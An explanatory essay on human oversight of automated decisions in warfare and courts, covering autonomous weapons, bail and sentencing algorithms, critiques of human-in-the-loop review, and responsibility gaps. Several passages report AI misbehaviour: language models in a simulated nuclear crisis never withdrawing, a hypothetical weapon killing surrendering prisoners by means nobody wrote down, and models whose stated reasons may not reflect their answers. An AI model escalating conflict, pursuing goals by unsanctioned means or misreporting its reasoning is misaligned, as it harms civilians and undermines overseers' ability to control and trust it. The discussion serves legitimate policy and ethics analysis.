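Wood's main example is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are at home. The commander can also load a list of markings it must never attack, require all its sensors to agree before it fires, and set it to switch off after an hour. Nobody can stop the weapon after launch, but people have already ruled out most of the ways it could go wrong. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which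 people set the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks control requires people only in the policy loop.

Wood assumes that armies try in good faith to obey the law, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also says that his argument is not necessarily a case for using autonomous weapons. He is right to be careful, because control in his sense does not rule out terrible results. In his view, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls it, and is using it criminally. So a commander may be in full control of the tank-hunter and still kill a bulldozer driver. How often that happens depends on whether the area stays as empty as the commander expected.

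Requiring several sensors to agree helps less than it seems to. If each of three sensors mistook a civilian vehicle for a tank one time in ten, and their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together one time in a thousand. But a bulldozer, like a tank, is large, metal, loud and heavy, so when one sensor mistakes it for a tank, the others often will too. Wood suggests adding a camera, which could show that the vehicle has no gun.

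No such signature identifies a person as a fighter. An armed man without a uniform may be an insurgent or a farmer guarding his sheep, and a soldier who was a lawful target at launch may be wounded or surrendering ten minutes later. Wood's method therefore works well for tanks, warships and radars. It works well for people only where almost nobody but enemy soldiers could be present and the weapon can recognise surrender.

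### When overruling the machine adds mistakes

A person can improve a machine's decisions even when the machine is more accurate overall. Suppose that a program decides 1,000 bail cases and gets 100 wrong, and a judge overrules it 80 times. If 50 of those changes correct a mistake and 30 create one, the number of mistakes falls to 80. If those numbers are reversed, it rises to 120. When all mistakes count equally, the judge helps as long as more than half of the changes are right. A judge who would do much worse than the program across all 1,000 cases could achieve this by overruling it only on the basis of information it lacks, such as a defendant's upcoming hospital stay.

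The person's powers also matter. A judge can usually change a decision in either direction, so a judge can jail someone the program would have released. An officer who can only refuse strikes cannot order a wrongful strike that the program had correctly decided against. Refusing a strike can still lead to deaths, because a fighter who escapes may kill someone later, or the commander may use artillery instead and kill more civilians. But these harms are indirect and uncertain. The claim that a human veto leads to deaths is much stronger when people die as a direct result of not firing.

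Missile defence is the clearest example. A missile flying at 800 metres per second that comes over the horizon 24 kilometres from a ship will hit in 30 seconds. In that time, the crew must notice it, make sure it isn't a friendly aircraft, choose a weapon and fire, preferably early enough for a second try. A gun with a range of two kilometres has only two and a half seconds to stop it. If ten missiles arrive together, nobody can consider each one. Ships therefore have automatic modes. Aegis, an American naval system that dates from the 1970s, can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. Davidovic explains that the commander chooses its settings in advance, allowing more autonomy for some kinds of threat than for others. The commander still exercises judgment, but mostly before the attack.

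### From missiles to people

Jamming also pushes armies towards autonomy. A remotely piloted drone sends video and receives commands by radio. An enemy who floods those frequencies with noise can cut the link, and the drone then turns back, crashes or continues by itself. Davidovic gives two American examples. CODE, a project to let groups of drones work together under one person, relies more on autonomy when the enemy interferes with radio signals. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can continue to its target if it loses contact in the last moments before impact.

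The missile continues towards a target that somebody has already chosen. Jamming is a good reason to build missiles that can do this, but a weaker reason to let a drone choose new targets after it loses contact. An army can also keep a pilot in charge by guiding the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect, though the cable limits the drone's range.

Missile defence differs from attacks on people in other ways. Its intended target is a machine, and a fast object heading for a warship is rarely civilian, although automated air defences have contributed to the deaths of friendly pilots. Defenders also cannot choose when a missile arrives, whereas an attacking army can often wait for a better view.

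Davidovic doubts that the move to human targets changes much. Suppose an officer is permitted to shoot someone in enemy uniform who is carrying a rocket launcher towards a base. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between picking out that person and telling the base's automatic defences to fire at anyone who meets the same description, if the information is equally good. That condition is demanding, because an officer who looks at the man may notice something the description leaves out, such as that he has dropped the launcher or is a prisoner whose captors are forcing him to walk ahead of them.

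The argument from speed therefore extends to attacks on people in some cases. It is strong when a base is under attack in an area without civilians and a delay of seconds could kill the defenders, but weak for a planned strike on a house, where the attacker has days. Heller expects combat between machines to become too fast for people to follow, especially when swarms of drones share information and choose targets together. If so, armies will need automatic defences against the swarms. They won't need automatic attacks on people for that reason, although a government that is losing a war may use them anyway.

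### Consistency in court

Courts have time to deliberate, so the case for machines there rests on human bias and inconsistency. Sunstein calls unwanted variation between judgments "noise". In The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he compares it to a lottery in which disability claimants get different results in the same case because they drew different judges. A defendant at a bail hearing faces a similar lottery. A table of points such as the Public Safety Assessment always gives the same record the same score. A language model is less consistent, since it may answer a question differently when someone rewords it.

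Judges also share some mistakes. Sunstein (2019) argues in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* that they give too much weight to the current charge, which he calls "Current Offense Bias". They underestimate the risk from dangerous people arrested for something minor and overestimate it from harmless people facing serious charges. Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) reports an estimate that the strictest judges could jail fewer than half as many people without any loss in crime reduction. Sunstein (2022) accepts in *Governing by Algorithm?* that software can perpetuate discrimination if its data, or the outcome it predicts, already reflects discrimination. An arrest is such an outcome, because it depends partly on whom the police choose to stop.

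Bail suits this argument because someone can check the prediction by seeing whether a released defendant comes to court. Two judges might sentence the same burglar to one year and three years, and there is no similar way to check which sentence was right.

Statistics can make the difficulty precise. If a right sentence exists, the average squared error of many sentences is:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

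Bias is the gap between the average sentence and the right one, and noise is the standard deviation of the sentences. Suppose that the right sentence is two years and that half the judges give one year and half give three. Their bias is zero, their noise is one year, and their average squared error is 1. A program that always gives the same sentence has no noise. Its squared error is 0.25, lower than the judges', if that sentence is two and a half years, but 9 if it is five years. Researchers can measure noise by showing the same file to many judges, but they need to know the right sentence to measure bias. Without knowing it, they can show that a sentencing program is more consistent than judges, but not that it is more just.

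Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposes to avoid this problem by evaluating an AI judge by its written opinions. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argues that if a program's opinions regularly win competitions against those of human judges, and its makers can protect it against hacking, people should in principle accept it as a judge. According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), a panel of people would compare the opinions, as in a legal Turing test. Volokh sees little reason to prefer a human judge who does worse work.

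Kieffaber (2026) goes further in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, arguing that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, are committed to welcoming machines. Kieffaber imagines a new country in 2030 where elected people write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. The model can also give advisory opinions, so people could ask whether something is legal before they do it. That would be a real benefit that human courts rarely offer. But if a statute allows one to three years for burglary, neither a judge nor a model can determine the sentence from its words alone.

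Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even if an AI's answer matches a good judge's, it comes from correlations in legal texts, not from the kind of reasons that make a judicial decision valid. Current models do write out reasons, though these may not be what produced the answer. The same is true of a judge who feels that a defendant is guilty and finds the arguments afterwards. Volokh's test would treat the AI and this judge alike, which seems reasonable for a reader who has only the written opinion to go on.

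A more serious weakness of the test is that it rewards persuasion, and a gifted writer could make a prison term of one year or three sound just. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* proposes three ways to show that a machine is more accurate, through consensus, comparison and process. Consensus, at least, should work for easy cases, because a program that departs from an answer nearly every lawyer accepts is probably wrong. It helps little with the burglar, about whom good judges disagree. Volokh's test is not unfair to people, since governments appoint human judges on no better evidence than he demands. But nobody can count the errors that a human judge adds in sentencing, so the case for a machine there has to rest on consistency, speed and cost.

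### When one system replaces many people

Copies of one program can all make the same mistake at once, whereas judges or soldiers make their mistakes separately. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each decide once, on the same day, whether to attack, and each has a 10 percent chance of attacking wrongly, independently of the others. About 100 will attack wrongly, and the total will rarely be far from that. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a program make these decisions instead, with a 5 percent chance that a hidden fault makes every copy attack wrongly and no mistakes otherwise. The expected number of wrongful attacks is only 50, but there is a 5 percent chance of 1,000 in a single day.

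Someone who only wants to minimise expected deaths should choose the program. But 1,000 wrongful attacks at once may be more than ten times as bad as 100, because they could start a wider war before anyone found the fault. In court, the harm usually builds more slowly. A program that overrates the risk posed by people with a certain kind of record will do so in every courtroom that uses it. With human judges, some of those people would get a judge who assessed them differently, and the difference might alert someone to the problem.

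Shared faults also give an enemy more to gain, because a trick that fools one copy of a program will probably fool every copy, whereas soldiers may not all fall for the same trick. If an army programs its weapons not to attack anything with certain markings, an enemy who learns what they are can paint them on its tanks. Volokh's condition about hacking matters for the same reason.

People also share faults. Sunstein argues that judges in general make the same mistake about the current charge, and Heller notes that soldiers under stress tend to adopt their group's view. A shared fault is also easier to repair in software, because an engineer can correct every copy in a day and there is no known way to correct every judge quickly. An army or a court system can limit the damage by introducing a program gradually, checking it against a second program built on different data, and keeping the power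 to switch it off. These measures work only if someone compares the program's decisions with what happened. A court can do this for missed hearings, but an army will find it much harder for people it has killed in territory it doesn't control.

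## The view that a human check is often no safeguard

Many governments compromise between human and machine decisions by having software make a recommendation and a person make the final decision. Some critics think this compromise often protects nobody. They agree that machines make serious mistakes but doubt that a person's approval prevents many of them. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to corporate greenwashing, because people use it to make a system sound safe without examining what the human does.

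### What the policies ask of people

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings on the human role when governments use algorithms. He found three types:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. All are laws or bills, and the best known is the European Union's data protection law.
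- Fourteen stress human discretion. Ten of these concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare, and emphasise that staff may overrule the score.
- Seven require "meaningful" human input, to rule out reviewers who approve everything.

Green concludes that people cannot do what these policies ask. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is easy to evade because, on a literal reading, any clerk who clicks "approve" satisfies it. Discretion gives people real power, but in most of the research he reviews they use it badly, accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice. "Meaningful" input usually requires that reviewers can overrule the tool, understand it and consider everything else that matters. Judges can already overrule risk scores, but explaining how a tool works can backfire by making people trust its wrong answers more, and training reduces people's deference to software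 without eliminating it.

A more general reason to doubt human checks is that an agency often buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to notice when its predictions are wrong. Green thinks that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That is plausible for the prediction itself, since nobody at a bail hearing can look up whether the defendant will be arrested again, but less so for the facts behind it. For example, a clerk can discover that a missed hearing on the defendant's record belongs to another man with the same name.

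Green also concludes that the promise of human oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument that it suspected of error and bias. The court let judges use the scores in sentencing if they kept their discretion and received a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and changing sentences is the effect the court feared. The court could answer that a score may matter in close cases even though it made no difference in this one, but a judge's discretion still doesn't make the score more accurate.

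In a more extreme case, Detroit's police chief admitted that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96 percent of the time, so a perfect reviewer would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Such matches could still help detectives who investigated each one, but Detroit police arrested a man based solely on a wrong match. Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs this many corrections.

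### Making the agency prove its case

Green wants to move the burden from the person who reviews each case to the agency that chooses the tool. Under his proposal for "institutional oversight", an agency would have to do the following before using an algorithm for important decisions:

1. Explain in writing why the tool suits the decision. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the tool was, and Green includes police facial recognition among them.
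2. Test whether people can work with it, if the plan relies on them. Researchers would run experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners such as judges.
3. Publish the results and get approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

After approval, the agency would keep recording how staff use the tool, for instance to see whether they overrule it more harshly when the defendant is Black.

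The role he gives to people depends on how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is for that task:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide, with help from the tool only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy tool** | The tool decides, alone or with limited supervision | People decide, with help from the tool only if research shows a benefit |

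Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse where a good tool applies clear rules. Bail belongs on the right of the table because judges must weigh a prediction against other considerations. The randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County provides the kind of evidence he wants, but New Jersey adopted the tool in 2017, three years before Imai and colleagues published their evaluation.

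The proposal puts a heavier burden on new tools than on existing practice. If judges working alone jail many harmless people, they will keep doing so while the tools are tested. Experiments may also mislead, since a judge in a laboratory does not have to fear the headlines if a released defendant kills someone. A city council may approve a popular surveillance tool that mainly harms a minority. These are reasons to test quickly and to test existing practice too, but they don't justify assuming that oversight works.

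### Nine jobs for one person

Nobody can test whether a reviewer does the job well without knowing what the job is. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that lawmakers rarely specify it. These three American law professors, who disagree about how far to trust algorithms, list nine purposes that a person may serve:

- correcting errors, bias, or a result that does not fit an unusual case
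- taking over or stopping the system in an emergency
- giving reasons for the decision
- protecting the dignity of the person it affects
- bearing the liability or blame
- showing that the authorities have done something about the risk
- slowing the system down
- keeping a human worker in a job
- helping people use the system

Police facial recognition, which Crootof and colleagues use as a case study, shows how these purposes can conflict. Suppose a city requires an officer to confirm every match before an arrest. An officer who is there to correct errors needs the original photographs, some training and the power to reject a match. One who is there to explain the decision must understand how the system reached the match but doesn't need the power to change it, and one who is there to take the blame only has to be present.

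Suppose the city buys software that lets the officer compare faces twice as fast and still catch the same errors. The police can then search for twice as many people. This helps someone who wanted fewer false arrests but frustrates anyone who wanted the officer to slow down surveillance. Or suppose the department disciplines the officer whenever a rejected match turns out to be the culprit. The department then has someone to blame, but the officer will be reluctant to reject doubtful matches.

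American doctors already face a similar conflict. Many states require them to consult software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. The company behind it insists that the score does not replace a doctor's judgment, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution.

### When there is little time

In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues that a last-minute human veto in war becomes less reliable as the stakes and time pressure rise, because the operator must decide under stress and with incomplete information. Many people, by contrast, think a person's approval becomes more important as the stakes rise.

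Santoro gives the example of a drone that spots a white van after intelligence has linked such a van to a threat. The van may be carrying explosives or nothing dangerous. The operator judges by its movements, the time of day and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into the software, and if they are not, the operator is relying on a hunch. A situation too unusual for the software will probably defeat a stressed operator as well. Someone still has to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable to avoid missing a bomb, and Santoro wants the armed forces to settle this in advance. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, instead of second-guessing individual strikes.

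This argument works only if the operator knows nothing that the software doesn't. An operator who has just heard over the radio that a local clinic uses a white van has a good reason to stop the strike. Santoro also treats high stakes and haste as if they always occurred together. Planned strikes and sentencing leave time for review, and high stakes are a good reason for more review in those cases.

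Detecting failures by monitoring the whole system is also difficult. Suppose that 5 percent of strikes normally hit the wrong vehicle and that a fault doubles the rate. Over the next 100 strikes, the monitor should expect ten mistakes instead of five. But a system without the fault would still make eight or more mistakes by chance about 13 percent of the time, so the monitor might need well over 100 strikes to be confident that something had changed. The monitor would also have to find out which strikes were mistakes. A person who can veto individual strikes can at least prevent the first mistake.

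Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, agree that human approval in war is often nominal, but they attribute this to how armed forces organise the work rather than to haste. The United States and Israel both formally require a person to approve each target that software proposes. Küsters and Conradie argue that superiors may reward operators for the number of targets and seldom punish mistakes, that training is poor, and that a language model presents a wrong recommendation as fluently as a right one. Operators may then approve a target without knowing why the software chose it. An enemy could exploit this by feeding false data to the sensors, and the approval would still look valid on paper. The paper relies heavily on press reports for how operators behave, so its account of what goes wrong is less certain than the existence of the formal requirement.

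### One diagnosis, opposite policies

Critics who agree that human review often fails disagree about the remedy. Küsters and Conradie want to improve it, for instance by setting a minimum review time for each target. Santoro would stop relying on the individual veto as the main safeguard. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, want police to pause operational use of general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, until adequate evidence shows it is safe.

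Suppose again that a program gets 100 of 1,000 bail cases wrong, and that an audit finds 100 decisions are still wrong after judges have reviewed its advice. Review is then not reducing the number of mistakes, but the audit does not show which remedy to choose.

Forbidding the program helps only if judges would make fewer than 100 mistakes without it. If they would make 150, a ban adds 50. Relins and Birks argue that nobody can make this comparison properly for general-purpose AI. Researchers can count the errors of a risk score, but there is no agreed standard for a good summary of a witness statement. Human review does not easily solve the problem, because an officer can be sure that a summary omits nothing important only by reading the whole statement, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save. Still, police could measure quality better than this argument suggests by having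 experienced detectives grade a sample of summaries against the full statements, without knowing whether an officer or a model wrote each one.

Green wants to ban police facial recognition for a different reason. He thinks it would be unjust even if it made no mistakes, so counting errors cannot settle whether he is right.

Improving the review makes sense if it would prevent enough mistakes to justify the extra work. Suppose an extra hour of a judge's time on each of 1,000 cases reduced the mistakes from 100 to 80. Preventing each mistake would take 50 hours, which seems worthwhile if a mistake means months in jail, but not if it means a small fine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) is more hopeful than Green and treats oversight as something that organisations can design and evaluate. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes testing whether reviewers have enough time,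 access to the original evidence and a working way to overrule the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that many failures are outside the reviewer's control, and more training will not help someone whose screen doesn't show the evidence.

Dropping the human step would leave the 100 mistakes in place and free the judges' time. This is a good choice if the program is acceptable by itself and the judges were doing nothing else of value. The audit counted only mistakes, so it cannot show whether the judges were also doing other valuable work, such as listening to defendants, giving reasons and taking responsibility for the result.

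### What a weak check can still do

Even a reviewer who misses many errors may be better than none. Michigan used software called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, accused those who didn't reply of fraud, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong. When a person had reviewed the case, 44 percent were wrong, which is still terrible but much better. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap.

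A weak check may also deter deliberate misuse. A commander who wants to bomb a journalist's home must involve the officer who approves targets, and that officer might refuse or tell somebody later. The deterrent can work even if the officer almost never rejects a target. But the officer has to know whose home it is, not just its coordinates, and needs some protection against retaliation.

Human slowness can be useful when a crisis might escalate. Küsters and Conradie cite a simulated nuclear crisis in which three language models never chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Newer models may behave differently, and human leaders can be reckless too. But waiting for human approval gives leaders time to talk and get new information. Petrov waited about twenty minutes before he learned that the missile warning was false. That delay would be useless against a missile about to hit a ship,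 and a government may not accept delays in its own attacks if its enemy attacks without them.

The claim that weak review preserves skill is less convincing. People lose skills when a machine does the work, and a judge who only confirms scores gets little practice at deciding bail. Judges would have to decide some cases without the score to keep the skill. Weak review does preserve the position itself, with its staff and legal powers. A court that discovers a fault in its software can give an existing reviewer more time much faster than it can recreate a job it abolished years ago.

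Green's objection about false reassurance applies to all these benefits. If Michigan would have used its software even without a reviewer, adding one probably spared many people a false accusation. But if a legislature approves such a system only because it expects a person to catch the mistakes, the promise of review helps cause the false accusations that remain. An agency can avoid much of this danger by keeping the reviewer but judging the tool as if nobody would check its output, unless the agency has evidence that the check works.

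## Who answers for a wrong decision

A person who catches few of a machine's mistakes may still be worth keeping, because somebody should answer to the victims of the mistakes that person misses. Many opponents of autonomous weapons rely on this argument. They fear an accountability gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a wrong.

A commander who must answer for a wrong decision may owe the victims' families an explanation, owe them money, or deserve blame and prison. One of these can apply without the others. If a driver's brakes fail without warning and the car hits a cyclist, the driver should explain what happened and an insurer should pay, but the driver should not go to prison.

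### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary rule that people answer only for what they can control. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because nobody expects a candle to explode. Matthias argues that machines that learn while they work do not fit this rule. He imagines a Mars vehicle that records which terrain was easy to cross and steers accordingly. If it drives into a hole, the operator did not steer it there, and the programmer could not have known what it would learn on Mars. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society has to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

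Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to war and reaches a stricter conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument has five steps:

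1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer cannot, having neither chosen nor predicted the attack.
3. The commander cannot, having had no control over it.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. So the army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow defends the first step partly by appealing to dignity. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that courts can't deter war crimes if they can't find anyone to prosecute. He allows for accidents, because the rule excludes only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are among them.

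The argument does not cover every autonomous weapon. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were morally like artillery, whose shells sometimes miss. The Harpy is probably like artillery too, unlike an aircraft that weighs the burden of guarding prisoners.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. If they have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes over the responsibility by using it anyway. And if the weapon learns from experience, holding its programmers responsible for what it does would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

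The warning only moves responsibility from the maker to the army, so it does not create a gap. The comparison with parents is stronger, but an army can weaken it by refusing to let a weapon learn after testing. A manufacturer also has more influence than a parent, because it chooses what the weapon learns from and decides when the weapon is good enough to sell. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) conclude in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. They think that either a harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. The philosopher Daniel Tigard also denies the gap, because he thinks people's ways of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

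Sparrow's case for excusing the commander relies on comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier is independent enough that his commander does not fully control him, but too young to bear the blame for what he does. Sparrow thinks nobody is responsible when such children kill civilians, and that the same will be true when autonomous weapons do.

But the law does punish people for sending children to fight. In its first conviction, the International Criminal Court found the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga guilty of recruiting and using child soldiers, regardless of what the children then did. The law could likewise hold a commander responsible for launching a weapon that nobody could control.

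Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, develops a similar idea by defining control. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The commander controlled whether people in the region faced the risk of such an attack, but not whether the drone bombed those particular soldiers, since in slightly different circumstances it would have bombed others or nobody.

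Himmelreich compares this with a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. Nobody would excuse the killer on the grounds that he did not control which captive died. Commanders usually have better intentions, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers on a dangerous mission in which a ranger and the injured climber die. The leader may have made the right choice but still has to explain it.

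This shows that someone nearly always owes an explanation. Whether that person also deserves blame depends on what they knew. Suppose tests show that one attack in 200 hits a civilian vehicle, and a commander plans 400 attacks. The commander can't know which attack will go wrong, but the chance that at least one will is about 87 percent. A commander who has read the tests may argue that the risk was worth taking, but not that a civilian death was unforeseeable. If nobody has tested the weapon, the commander has to answer for using it untested.

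Sparrow argues that punishing a machine would require it to suffer, in a way that would move us to sympathy or remorse if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet this condition. If one did, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and armies would lose one of their main reasons for sending machines to fight. Engineers can retrain or withdraw a faulty weapon to keep it from repeating the error. This serves one purpose of punishment, but it does not give the victims' families a culprit.

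### What the law punishes

A person can be morally responsible for a death without being guilty of a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime conviction. Customary international law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, sometimes also allows a conviction for recklessness, which means knowingly taking the risk. Carelessness is not enough under either. Heller explains that a soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly mistakes it for an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent.

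Someone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is as guilty as someone who uses a rifle. The guilty person may be hard to find among the many who built, bought, tested and launched the weapon, but the number of people involved can also help prosecutors, who need only one person who knew enough. Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who launched it did not know it could make this mistake. The programmer did, so a court could convict the programmer of helping to commit the crime, but it could not convict anyone if nobody had foreseen the mistake.

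Under command responsibility, a military commander can also be convicted for failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under his or her effective control. The commander is liable if he or she knew or should have known about the crimes, whereas a civilian superior must have known or consciously disregarded clear information about them. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Naser Orić that prosecutors need not name the culprits if they show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control.

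But almost all scholars agree that a weapon does not count as a subordinate. If nobody who built or used it had a guilty state of mind, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The first unforeseen massacre may therefore go unpunished. If a second followed, the people who had kept using the weapon would find it much harder to claim they suspected nothing.

If a country's armed forces break the laws of war, the country owes reparation, whether a person or a program selected the target. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier was guilty. However, the government can argue that a reasonable mistake did not break the law. Victims also find it hard to enforce their claims because national courts usually grant foreign governments immunity.

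In 1988, an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The navy punished none of the crew. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. State responsibility often achieves no more than this, with taxpayers compensating some of the families years later and no individual accepting the blame.

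### Mistakes that go unpunished today

Heller answers the accountability argument against autonomous weapons with cases of human error. A bombardier whose bombs drift into a village in an unexpected wind is not a war criminal, and neither is a soldier who shoots a child because he mistakes her stuffed animal for a grenade. If people's honest mistakes already go unpunished, the accountability gap is an objection to autonomous weapons only if these weapons widen it.

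In 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew thought they were firing at a different building. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

Bo (2025) replied to Heller in the same journal with *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, accepts that the gap already exists but objects that Heller treats it as inevitable. Bo attributes the gap partly to laws written mainly to punish intended harm and partly to a lack of political will. Many people contribute to a strike, software adds more, and each of them can blame someone else. The analyst can blame the commander for demanding an unrealistic estimate of civilian deaths,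 and the commander can blame bad intelligence.

Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors cleanly. Armed forces mostly plan to use people and machines together, so an error may begin with a mislabelled training image and end with an officer who trusts the result. There are also no good statistics on how often people alone choose the wrong target. When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software. She expects future cases to depend more on failures of supervision and on which risks people could foresee.

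Bo is right that one gap does not excuse another. But if the law is too lenient towards careless killing, legislators should make it stricter for everyone, including the bombardier. A ban on autonomous weapons would not do that. The lack of statistics is a more serious problem for Heller, because his argument depends on machines making no more of these unpunished errors than soldiers do.

Heller's comparison also doesn't cover Sparrow's case, in which an aircraft kills prisoners because they are a burden. Heller's soldiers make honest mistakes, but a soldier who killed prisoners for that reason would be a murderer. If a weapon did it and nobody had foreseen it, the killing would look like murder, but nobody would be guilty of it. Heller would say that the weapon only carries out rules that people gave it, but a system trained to pursue a goal may reach it by means that nobody wrote down.

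Suppose soldiers on one kind of mission kill ten civilians by mistake and murder two, and courts punish one of the murders. Autonomous weapons on the same kind of mission kill six people in ways nobody foresaw, and no one is punished. Unpunished deaths fall from eleven to six, but the chance that someone is punished for a given death falls from one in twelve to zero. Heller would prefer the weapons because they kill fewer people. Sparrow would forbid them, however few people they killed, because no one would be responsible for the deaths. Sparrow's position is hard to accept here, since it would let six more people die to preserve a one-in-twelve chance of punishing someone for a death.

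Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts more generally that responsibility gaps are a serious problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that it makes no sense to speak of a responsibility gap that bothers no one. That may be how people use the words, but it doesn't settle how many lives it is worth losing to avoid the gap.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

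An army could reduce the responsibility gap by deciding beforehand who will answer for a machine's actions. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would rely on the chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among people of different ranks. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of a high office.

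The US Navy may remove a captain from command if her crew negligently hits another ship while she is asleep. Filler explains in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that her job included building a crew that could act responsibly without her. He concludes that any accountability gap comes from an institution's choices, not from the technology. He also warns that a record is not a substitute for accountability. Software can log all the information it used to recommend a target, which helps investigators, but somebody still has to answer for the strike.

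Losing a command is very different from going to prison. Someone who offers to serve another person's sentence does not become guilty of the crime. Kiener (2022) therefore rejects the idea that a commander can accept punishment in advance, but argues that people can make themselves answerable for a machine's harm, even after it has happened. A promise to explain and apologise seems reasonable, but agreeing in advance to go to prison for whatever a machine may do would only give the public someone to punish.

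### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to prevent gaps through design. They set two conditions for meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises that they are answerable for it.

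Suppose a commander wants to destroy rocket launchers and spare farmers. A drone that attacks any lorry carrying long tubes fails the tracking condition, because it would also attack lorries carrying irrigation pipes. An officer who knows about this flaw and uses the drone only far from farmland meets the tracing condition and reduces the harm the flaw can cause. If the officer doesn't know about the flaw and nobody else involved understands it, the arrangement fails the tracing condition even if the officer approves every strike. A human in the loop is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the conditions.

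Himmelreich notes that this account requires a lot of the machine, whereas his own requires more of the commander. It is also unclear how much understanding the tracing condition requires. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its output, so a strict version would exclude all such networks. A weaker version would require someone to know when the network fails. That seems sufficient, since a dog handler has to know what makes the dog bite but not how its brain works.

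### The moral crumple zone

An operator with little control over a machine can take the blame for an accident, which protects the organisation behind it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Bo cites research that found this pattern in aviation, where automatic systems took over more and more of the flying but the responsibility stayed with the pilots.

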